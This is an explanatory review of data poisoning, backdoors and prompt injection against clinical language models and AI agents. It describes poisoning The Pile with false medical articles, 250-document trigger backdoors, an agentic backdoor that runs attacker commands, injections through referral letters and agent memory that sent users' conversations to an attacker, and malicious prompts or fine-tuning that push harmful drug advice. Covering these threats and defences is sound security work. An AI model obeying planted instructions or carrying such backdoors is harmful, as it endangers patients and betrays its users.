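# Data poisoning and prompt injection in clinical language models and AI agents

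## What are data poisoning and prompt injection, and why do they work?

Data poisoning and prompt injection both attack a language model through the text it takes in. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker places text, whether typed or in an image, in what the trained model reads while in use. Both matter in medicine because developers are building language models into clinical documentation and triage, where much of the text comes from outside the hospital. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats to these systems by whether they arise before a model enters clinical use, as poisoning does, or afterward, as injection does.

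### How text reaches a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer gathers a huge body of text, much of it from the open internet, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. The resulting base model can continue a paragraph about heart failure but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it to do so. According to the taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, people usually write sample answers for the model to imitate, then reviewers compare its outputs, and the developer trains it towards the outputs they preferred. A hospital or its vendor may then fine-tune the model again on medical text.

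After that the weights normally stay fixed, so anything the model needs to know about today's patient has to arrive in its input. The model receives this input as one sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows separate messages. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to a widely used software library, explains that every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developer trained it for chat, and that the surrounding software converts the messages, each with a role, into that sequence, often with control tokens that mark the structure. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the user message contains the request, and a tool result contains what a search or database returned, though the labels vary a little between companies. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software also fetches documents from a store and adds them to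 the same sequence before the model answers.

Developers also use the roles to rank authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and tool outputs "should inform but not command" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*).

For example, a hospital ward might use a discharge assistant that reads the referral letter an outside practice sent with the patient, searches clinical guidelines, drafts medication orders, and sends messages to the patient and the pharmacy. Goh and colleagues sketch a similar assistant that does somewhat less. The assistant is an agent, which is a language model that works in steps and acts through tools. When a clinician asks it to prepare a discharge, the software puts the vendor's system prompt first and the clinician's request after it. The model outputs a call for the referral letter, and the software fetches the letter and appends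 it to the sequence. The model then calls for a guideline search, and the software appends the results. By the time the model drafts its first order, its input may contain text written by a dozen people, only some of whom work for the hospital.

### Poisoning the data a model learns from

A data poisoner needs what NIST calls training data control, the ability to insert or change some of the training examples. The attacker does not need access to the model or to know which hospital will use it. Publishers sometimes distribute a training set as a list of web addresses instead of text, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, but developers sometimes collect them from many people, any of whom could be dishonest.

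Some poisoning makes a model more prone to falsehoods in general, while targeted poisoning changes its answers to particular questions. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger, such as a phrase or an image pattern. A backdoored discharge assistant might draft sensible orders for months and make errors only when a letter contains a certain harmless-looking phrase.

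Data poisoning works because pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict whatever text it is given, including false sentences about drugs. Nothing in the procedure checks who wrote the text. People could check in principle, but there is too much of it. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Goh and colleagues consider full screening by medical experts impractical, and add that models trained on poisoned data do about as well on standard medical benchmarks as those trained on clean data. Backdoors are even harder to detect, because the model appears normal to a tester who doesn't happen to use the trigger.

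An attacker can also alter a model's weights instead of its training data, for instance by publishing the altered model for others to download. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it requires control of the model itself.

### Injecting text into what a model reads

Willison (2022), a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in his blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted some odd results with OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside had asked the model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to print something else instead of translating, and GPT-3 followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. Willison thought the results mattered because companies were already building products that combined their own instructions with a stranger's text and sent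 the whole string to the model.

In those early cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in web pages or emails that the model reads. They found that Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, followed instructions on that page that the user could not see. They also described how attackers could email the text to an assistant that processes messages automatically, or hide it in an image.

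Direct injection arrives in the user's message, so the attacker only needs to be able to query the model. Indirect injection arrives in material the system reads, so the attacker needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify a document or page that the model will take in. NIST points out that the victim of indirect injection is often the user, such as a clinician who asks for a discharge summary.

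This division is less clear when users copy and paste text. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers tricking users into pasting malicious text into the chat. The text then has the user's authority because it arrives in the user's message, even though an attacker wrote it.

### Why the database cure does not carry over

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Suppose a hospital web page asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a query in SQL, the standard database language. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a blank for the surname, and the database determines which parts of the query are commands before the surname is filled in. The database therefore treats whatever the visitor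 typed only as a value.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works for databases and fails for language models. SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to separate code from values. Natural language has no grammar of that kind, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Referral letters, for example, are full of instructions such as "repeat the potassium in a week" and "continue the antibiotic until Friday". A useful assistant has to carry these into its draft plan, so it can't disregard every instruction in a letter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that users often want an agent to pick up new instructions as it works. The hard part is deciding which ones it may safely follow.

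Willison at first hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data as two separate inputs. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered one, but that model was still vulnerable to injection through the data input. By April 2023, Willison thought that making the idea work would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the model designs of the time.

Some security specialists now consider the analogy with SQL injection hazardous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that it leads developers to expect a complete fix. He wrote that inside a language model there is only ever the next token, and he prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone manipulates into using privileges they don't have themselves.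 For example, a person who writes a referral letter has no right to draft orders in the hospital's system, but the discharge assistant does, so that person can put instructions in the letter to make the assistant draft them.

Role labels do leave a trace in the model's internal activity, so "only ever the next token" is a little too strong. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured this trace by wrapping identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and training simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to tell from the internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels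 were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text.

Text that sounds like a role produces the same internal signal as text labelled with that role, and when style and label conflict, the signal follows the style. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They also found it in other models, where text written like a user's request still registered mainly as user text after they had labelled it a tool result. Probes show only what can be read from a model's internals, which may not be what drives its behaviour, but two further results make a link between role confusion and behaviour more convincing. Injections succeeded more often when the probes registered stronger confusion, and rewording one kind of attack text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument eliminated most of its effect.

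### Jailbreaks, orders and arguments

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, which Willison (2024), quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, objected to. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and it can't occur unless the two are joined. For example, a user who presents a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction is jailbreaking, while a stranger whose letter alters another patient's discharge plan is using prompt injection. Usage varies, though. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role, and injected text can also contain a jailbreak.

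For medicine, the distinction between instructing and persuading injections probably matters more. An instructing injection gives the model an order, such as to leave an allergy out of the summary. A persuading injection contains no command but supports a false conclusion, for example by citing in a letter an invented guideline under which the patient's dose should double. Even if there were a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query and the model treated the letter purely as data, the false guideline would still be in the data that the assistant has to weigh. Role confusion explains why planted orders work, but persuading text can succeed even when the model has correctly identified where the text came from.

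### Who can write what the assistant reads

The table goes through the inputs of the discharge assistant, including the ones it took in long before the hospital bought it.

| Input | Who can write it | Attack it allows | How long planted text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone who publishes on the web; buyers of lapsed domains | Data poisoning | As long as the hospital uses that model |
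| Fine-tuning data | Authors of clinical notes, paid annotators, vendor staff | Data poisoning | As long as the hospital uses that model |
| Downloaded model file | Its publisher; anyone who alters and republishes it | Model poisoning | As long as the hospital uses that model |
| System prompt | Vendor and hospital IT staff | Insider tampering | Until someone corrects it |
| Clinician's message | The clinician; the author of anything the clinician pastes in | Direct injection | One conversation |
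| Patient record | Hospital staff, other hospitals through imported notes, patients through forms | Indirect injection | As long as the entry stays in the record |
| Referral letter | The outside practice; anyone who can forge or alter its letters | Indirect injection | Each time the assistant opens the letter |
| Guideline store | Guideline authors, the store's editors, anyone with upload rights | Indirect injection | Until someone deletes the document |
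| Web search results | Any website owner | Indirect injection | As long as the page stays up |
| Agent memory | The assistant itself, from anything it read earlier | Indirect injection | Until someone clears the memory |
| Replies and other agents' outputs | Patients, pharmacies, outside software | Indirect injection | One task, unless the software saves them |

Narisetty and colleagues treat only the system prompt and the user's own message as trusted, and they concede that trust in the user's message can be misplaced. They treat everything lower in the table as untrusted, including the assistant's memory.

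People also speak of "poisoning" the guideline store and the memory, which causes some confusion. NIST classes the poisoning of a RAG store as indirect prompt injection, while Goh and colleagues list embedding, the conversion of text into numbers that many RAG systems use for searching, among the stages at which data poisoning can happen. NIST's classification is better because the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged. The planted text stays in the store, and the model reads it each time a search retrieves it. A false document about one drug therefore has no effect on a discharge that involves no search on that drug. Deleting the document ends the attack, whereas nobody can delete a poisoned page from a model that has already learned from it.

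An agent's memory can be attacked in a similar way, except that the agent itself saves the malicious text. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could copy itself into a model's memory and so persist across sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a later case of this in ChatGPT's Mac app, where an injection in an untrusted document or website wrote instructions into the app's "Memories" feature. A single exposure was enough to make the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

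One letter can also be used for both attacks. If the hospital files it in the record and later fine-tunes a model on its notes, the injection becomes training data.

### Testing against fixed and moving attackers

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Studies define that result differently. With the discharge assistant, a study could count every draft order for the wrong drug, or only those a clinician would have signed, and the second rate would presumably be lower.

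It also matters when the attacker chooses the text. A static attack is fixed in advance, often as part of a public test set, while an adaptive attack is designed or revised against the particular defence being tested. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, discussed a study in which Milad Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a static test measures resistance to a known list of texts, which readers mistake for resistance to attackers. Someone who forges a referral letter usually cannot see what the assistant does with it, which makes adapting harder, but they may well be able to practise beforehand on the same commercial model.

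## How much poisoned text does it take to corrupt a model in pretraining?

Researchers measure the poison in a pretraining set either as a share of the training tokens or as a number of documents. Which one determines success matters because training sets keep growing. An attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more text for every new generation of models, whereas a fixed number of documents gets easier to plant because a bigger crawl of the web offers more places to put them. Researchers reported a share, 0.001% of tokens, in the best-known medical experiment and a number, 250 documents, in a large experiment on backdoors. The results don't really conflict, because the first team planted false statements about medicine and the second planted a reaction to a trigger.

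### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They chose 60 medical concepts from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and counted how often The Pile mentions them. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. Each concept had well over 200,000 mentions on average, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

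In the paper's supplement, the team sorts The Pile's 22 parts by how easily someone could slip false text into them. They class seven as vulnerable, including GitHub, YouTube subtitles and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They class the other 15 as "stable". These include the abstracts and full papers from PubMed, the US index of medical research, which contain most of the medical mentions, though Common Crawl still contributes a significant share. Some of the stable labels are generous. Wikipedia has one, for example, though the team concedes that a false edit timed to coincide with a crawl could get in.

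The team wrote the false articles with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose safety filters did little to prevent this. They generated 5,000 articles for each targeted concept in the style of research papers, averaging 600 tokens each, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a total of 150,000 articles in 24 hours, which at 5,000 per concept means 30 targeted concepts. The other 30 concepts served as controls.

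The team replaced randomly chosen pieces of the training batches with false articles, which has much the same effect as editing The Pile itself. They trained one clean model and six models poisoned at rates of 0.5% or 1%, each with 1.3 billion weights and 31.4 billion training tokens. They had each model continue short openings, such as a concept's name followed by "treatment" or "risks". Medical experts judged 5,400 samples of text, according to *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, Kowatek's repost of a New Scientist article. Some poisoned models denied that covid-19 vaccines or antidepressants work. Some recommended treating asthma with metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug that can make it worse. Harmful answers also became more common on concepts that the false articles had not targeted.

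The 0.001% figure comes from a follow-up on vaccines that used larger models, with 4 billion weights and about 105 billion training tokens. With 0.01% of the tokens replaced, more than 10% of answers were harmful. With 0.001% replaced, which was about a million tokens or 2,000 articles, more than 7% were. According to Futurism's quotation from the paper, the smaller amount increased harmful content by 4.8%. This presumably means percentage points, because a relative increase of 4.8% would be far too small to detect in a few thousand samples. If so, the clean model's rate was 2–3%, and the poison roughly tripled it.

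So the widely cited figure applies to one topic and one model size, at the lowest dose for which the team found a significant effect. The dose-response is also oddly shallow, since a tenfold cut in poison reduced the excess harm by less than half. It would be risky to infer a general relationship between dose and harm from these two doses.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual tests, including MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and four other medical question sets. Small models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the list, so the team also averaged the results over every ordering of the options, and the poisoned models still matched the clean ones.

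This is probably because the tests use multiple-choice questions, whereas the harm appeared when the models wrote freely, and because the questions range over all of medicine. If 1% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions concerned vaccines, a model that got all of them wrong would lose only one percentage point. Models this small also usually score little better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could not lower their scores much. Larger models might therefore show more damage on the same tests, though the exams' breadth would still hide an attack on a narrow topic.

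Alber and colleagues then tried three standard remedies. They prompted the model with 0.001% poisoned training data to keep to evidence-based medicine, and they gave it the most similar of 23 million PubMed abstracts before each answer. They also fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced the harmful output. However, the models had never learned to follow instructions or use reference material, so the remedies might work better on an instruction-tuned model.

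### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The remedy that worked better leaves the model alone and checks what it writes. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triplets, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them. The team used BIOS, a graph that its developers compiled by algorithm from PubMed, and cut it down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The check has four steps:

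1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer as triplets, such as "metoprolol, may treat, asthma".
2. MedCPT, a small model trained on PubMed searches, finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the software ignores the approximate ones.
3. The software looks for the resulting triplet in the graph. If it isn't there, the claim counts as false.
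4. Another program looks for negations and reverses the verdict when it finds one. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" matches a triplet in which aspirin may treat it. That triplet is missing from the graph, so the original claim counts as true.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (sensitivity), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, was 85.7%. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, says the check runs in near-real time.

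The check's false-alarm rate makes these figures less impressive. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, and the four numbers are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. For a manual variant of the test, the same arithmetic gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%. If 7% of a model's answers were harmful, as in the vaccine experiment, only between one in nine and one in four of the flagged answers would be harmful, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

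The check also treats a true claim about a new drug as false until someone adds the drug to the graph. A triplet like the one above has no place for a dose, so the check would presumably pass an answer that recommended the right drug at ten times the right dose.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much text. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

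The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. When it increases by more than 50 after the trigger, the text is visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the about 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

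In a second experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that switched language, again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The same pattern appeared when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

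Alber's attack used a million tokens of vaccine misinformation, only about two and a half times Souly's 420,000. The two results imply much more different attack sizes for Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Alber and colleagues assumed that the poisoned share of the training data would stay constant, and estimated that an attack would take 40,000 articles. If Souly's constant number applied instead, 250 documents would be enough.

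### Does the number carry over to medical falsehoods?

The main reason for doubt is that clean text never contains the trigger, so a larger training set adds no examples of the trigger doing something else. More clean text can at most make the model gradually forget the backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did find that long training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. A false statement about a vaccine, however, competes with true statements about the same vaccine, and a training set twice as large contains roughly twice as many of those. If this argument is right, the attacker needs a certain ratio of false to true statements on the topic, so the poisoned text has to remain a fixed share of the training set as it grows.

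An experiment that held the number of false articles constant while increasing the amount of clean text about the same topic would settle this, but neither team ran one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) came fairly close in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining existing models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 topics from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time.

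About 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Of the rest, very roughly 10%, 40% and 85% were false, which is close to the share of false statements in the training text. Results were similar across model sizes. They seem to depend on the share of false statements, but they could also depend on the number, which rose with the share because the length of training was fixed.

There is also evidence that a roughly constant amount of poisoned text is enough, whatever the size of the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models on text that included short planted comparisons favouring one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.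 With 0.01% poison, a model with 65 million weights shifted by 9.5 percentage points. With a tenth of that share, a model with 709 million weights shifted by about as much, 11.1 points. The paper's ratio of training tokens to weights puts the number of planted tokens at about 260,000 for the smaller model and 284,000 for the larger one.

Other pairs in their results fit less well. More importantly, the planted comparisons had little to overcome, because ordinary web text doesn't settle whether Pfizer is better than Moderna. A planted claim that vaccines don't work would contradict much of that text.

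Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical reason to think that the amount of competing clean data matters. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text when a share ε of its training tokens is poison. In their own training runs the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

They were surprised that the exponent a was not a whole number. If the quantity that training minimises varies smoothly with ε, a small amount of poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near the best possible weights, error grows with the square of that distance, so the exponent should be 2.

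To explain the discrepancy, they built a simplified learner that they could solve exactly. Each training sample carries information about one coordinate, loosely a single fact. Most samples carry small values and a few carry very large ones, and a parameter q sets how quickly values become rarer as they grow. The learner clips values above a threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the real signal but gives a poisoned sample more influence, and the theory assumes the threshold that best balances the two.

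The exponent then depends on how much clean data each coordinate has. Where each coordinate has only a few clean samples, a single poisoned sample can dominate, so lowering ε only reduces the number of coordinates hit, and the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). Plentiful clean samples dilute the poison on every coordinate, and the damage then grows as ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the share of poisoned data to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth where clean data is scarce and to a hundredth where it is plentiful. The scarce case is more fragile when q is above about 1.24.

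If medical facts behave like these coordinates, a handful of documents might be enough to corrupt what a model states about an obscure drug, while corrupting what it states about vaccination would take far more. This is worrying because specific drug names were among the rarest medical terms in the Pile. But the theory describes overall quality on clean text, not the success of a targeted attack, and a backdoor can work perfectly while overall quality barely changes. Halder and colleagues also present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. Churina found some evidence against it, since common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones in her team's experiment. However, the experiment used the same schedule of false statements for all the facts, whereas on the web a common fact is stated correctly many more times than a specialised one.

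The figure of 250 probably doesn't apply to well-documented medical facts. It might apply to rarely discussed ones, but none of these studies tested that directly.

### Harder backdoors need more

Even for backdoors, 250 documents are not always enough, since gibberish is easier to teach than some other behaviors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then put them through a complete course of fine-tuning on clean data. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

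With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents, one 4-billion-weight model issued the command on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times Souly's number, it did so on 1.4%. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8%, so the exact values mean little. But 2,500 documents clearly produced a much weaker backdoor than 500,000. When the trigger was instead a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate with 0.1% poison was 92.7%.

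Hu's backdoors survived fine-tuning, but Graf's planted preferences mostly did not. In Graf's largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, a shift of 19 points at 0.1% poison shrank to 2.6 points after instruction tuning. One likely reason Hu's backdoors survived is that clean fine-tuning data contains nothing about the trigger, so the model has no occasion to unlearn it. Hu's documents also worked much better when they stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose than when they imitated a chat in which the attack happens. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model how to use its tools without correcting the false fact.

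### From a web comment to the training set

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it, and it may not reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments planted on other people's web pages are to get that far. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections and replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. They ran these copies through the text-extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The planted comments were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The last column below applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

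| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of crawled pages could therefore carry a planted comment into the training set, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages at random, or about 6,300 pages with comment sections. Automated software could easily handle the smaller number. At the same rates, getting in the 40,000 articles in Alber's estimate for Llama 2 would take about a million pages with comment sections.

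These totals are probably too low. A 37-word comment carries far less poison than one of Souly's 1,680-token documents, so 250 comments are not equivalent to 250 of those documents, and a comment box may not accept a 600-token article. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't post on real websites, where spam protection would have blocked some attempts. Other developers also filter their training data differently. Text planted through automated advertising would hardly ever get through, because the plain text that crawlers save doesn't include the ad's content.

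### Filtering and choosing sources

Dolma's filters removed nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with its ordinary comments intact, so the removals were not due to detecting the poison. The filters select whole pages by length, repetition, language and general quality, and an invented clinical trial in good academic English would presumably do well on all four.

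Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter built to find poison would need to catch nearly all of it. If 250 documents are enough to corrupt a model and the attacker publishes 25,000, a filter that removes 99% of them still leaves 250. Hu and colleagues add that poison written as ordinary prose gives a filter little to search for, especially if the trigger is also an ordinary string.

Rewriting works better against some attacks. Developers sometimes have a model rephrase web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison. But about two-thirds of the planted claims, which are the greater concern in medicine, survived. This is to be expected, since a good paraphrase preserves what a text claims.

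Choosing sources looks more promising because it doesn't depend on recognising a falsehood. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page to find text that appeared between crawls. Stripping comments would block the route they studied with little downside. It wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the website, or one who hides false articles in a page's invisible code, which NYU Langone describes as another way to poison training data.

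A stricter developer could train only on sources with some form of review, like The Pile's stable parts. That is hardly practical for a general model, since Common Crawl provides 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in some other open training sets. A developer could instead keep the open web for general language and take medical content mainly from reviewed sources. PubMed already contains most of The Pile's medical mentions, so the loss would be modest, although peer-reviewed papers can be wrong or fraudulent too. Using mainly reviewed medical sources would also raise the ratio of true to false statements about each drug. If the ratio argument is right, this should help against planted falsehoods even when some poison gets through. It would help against a trigger phrase only by keeping poisoned documents out, and 250 missed documents could be enough for that attack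 to work.

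## What can be planted when a model is fine-tuned, edited or downloaded?

Most hospitals and vendors download or rent an existing model and fine-tune it on medical text instead of pretraining their own. After pretraining, an attacker can still tamper with the fine-tuning examples, the weights, or the file that the hospital downloads. A fine-tuning set may contain only a thousand examples, so a few poisoned ones make up a much larger share of it than they would of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Whoever publishes a model controls all of its weights.

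### Harmful advice about real patients

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues tried two attacks using the same patient notes. In one, they added a malicious instruction to the prompt that accompanied each note, and in the other, they fine-tuned models on harmful answers. Both attacks were meant to make the model advise against the covid-19 vaccine, prescribe ibuprofen together with warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), and order unnecessary ultrasounds, X-rays, CT scans and MRIs.

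The 1,200 discharge notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified critical-care records from a Boston hospital. GPT-4 first condensed them from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. The team used 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing.

Yang and colleagues call the first attack prompt injection, but their attacker controls the application's hidden system prompt, as the operator of a custom chatbot would. This is closer to insider tampering than to an outsider putting instructions in a referral letter. The results therefore show how readily models follow a dishonest operator's instructions, and an outsider's text might succeed less often.

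For the second attack, the team paired the harmful answers from the first attack with the ordinary prompts. A model fine-tuned on these pairs gives harmful advice when asked the routine question about the vaccine, with nothing malicious and no secret trigger in its input. The table shows how often some of the models recommended the vaccine or the dangerous drug pair, as a percentage of test notes.

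| Model | Vaccine, no attack | Vaccine, malicious prompt | Vaccine, poisoned fine-tuning | Drug pair, no attack | Drug pair, malicious prompt | Drug pair, poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 6.5 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 80.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
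| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 74.1 |

Both attacks also increased unnecessary scans. GPT-4o recommended an MRI for 29.9% of patients without an attack, 93.5% with the malicious prompt and 97.0% after poisoned fine-tuning. The smaller Llama-2 models and Vicuna-13B were also vulnerable to both attacks. The malicious prompt had less effect on PMC-Llama, a medical model, but only because PMC-Llama was bad at following instructions. It was still vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning.

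The unattacked models are an uneven baseline. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to 8% of patients before any attack, and to 86.6% after fine-tuning on clean answers. Yang and colleagues define attack success as the share of the unattacked model's positive answers that the attack reversed, so the vaccine success rate for Llama-2 70B is based on about 16 patients.

The attacks also worked on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, although the malicious vaccine prompt had less effect on GPT-4 on these summaries. Case reports often describe the patient's outcome, which left less room to speculate about complications.

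Harmful answers became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set increased. For CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at about 75% poison, while for vaccines and ultrasounds it kept growing. These shares are very large compared with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining. This is probably because the clean and poisoned examples contained the same question about similar patients, so nothing in the input indicated which kind of answer to give.

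### Exam scores, weights and paraphrases

Poisoned fine-tuning barely changed GPT-4o's exam results. On MedQA, it scored 80.8% after training on clean data for the drug task and 80.2% after training on poisoned data. The largest drop was from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, but the three clean models also differed from one another by up to 6.1 points on that test. A buyer could not have identified the poisoned models from these scores. The attack had no trigger, though, so a buyer who tested the task itself by asking about the vaccine for 200 patients would have seen recommendations fall sharply.

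Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in the weights. They had fine-tuned the open models with LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product of two small trained matrices, A and B. In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest values in A and B were bigger after training on 50% poisoned data than on clean data, and bigger still at 100%. The difference was clearer in B. However, a hospital with a single model has no clean version to compare it with. Harmless training on unfamiliar material might also produce large values, since any big change in behaviour may need big changes in weights.

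The team then tried to weaken the attack by multiplying each LoRA weight x by 1 − αe^(−x). The attack success rate fell from 100% to 72% for X-rays, and by less for other tasks. The largest α they tried was 0.016, which changes a small weight by less than 2%, so it's surprising that the method helped at all.

Paraphrasing the prompt before it reaches the model was more effective. It reduced average attack success on GPT-4o by 33 percentage points for malicious prompts and 43 for poisoned fine-tuning, but on Llama-3.3 70B by only 6 and 17. When the team simulated an adaptive attacker by adding paraphrased prompts to the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

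### Changing one fact in the weights

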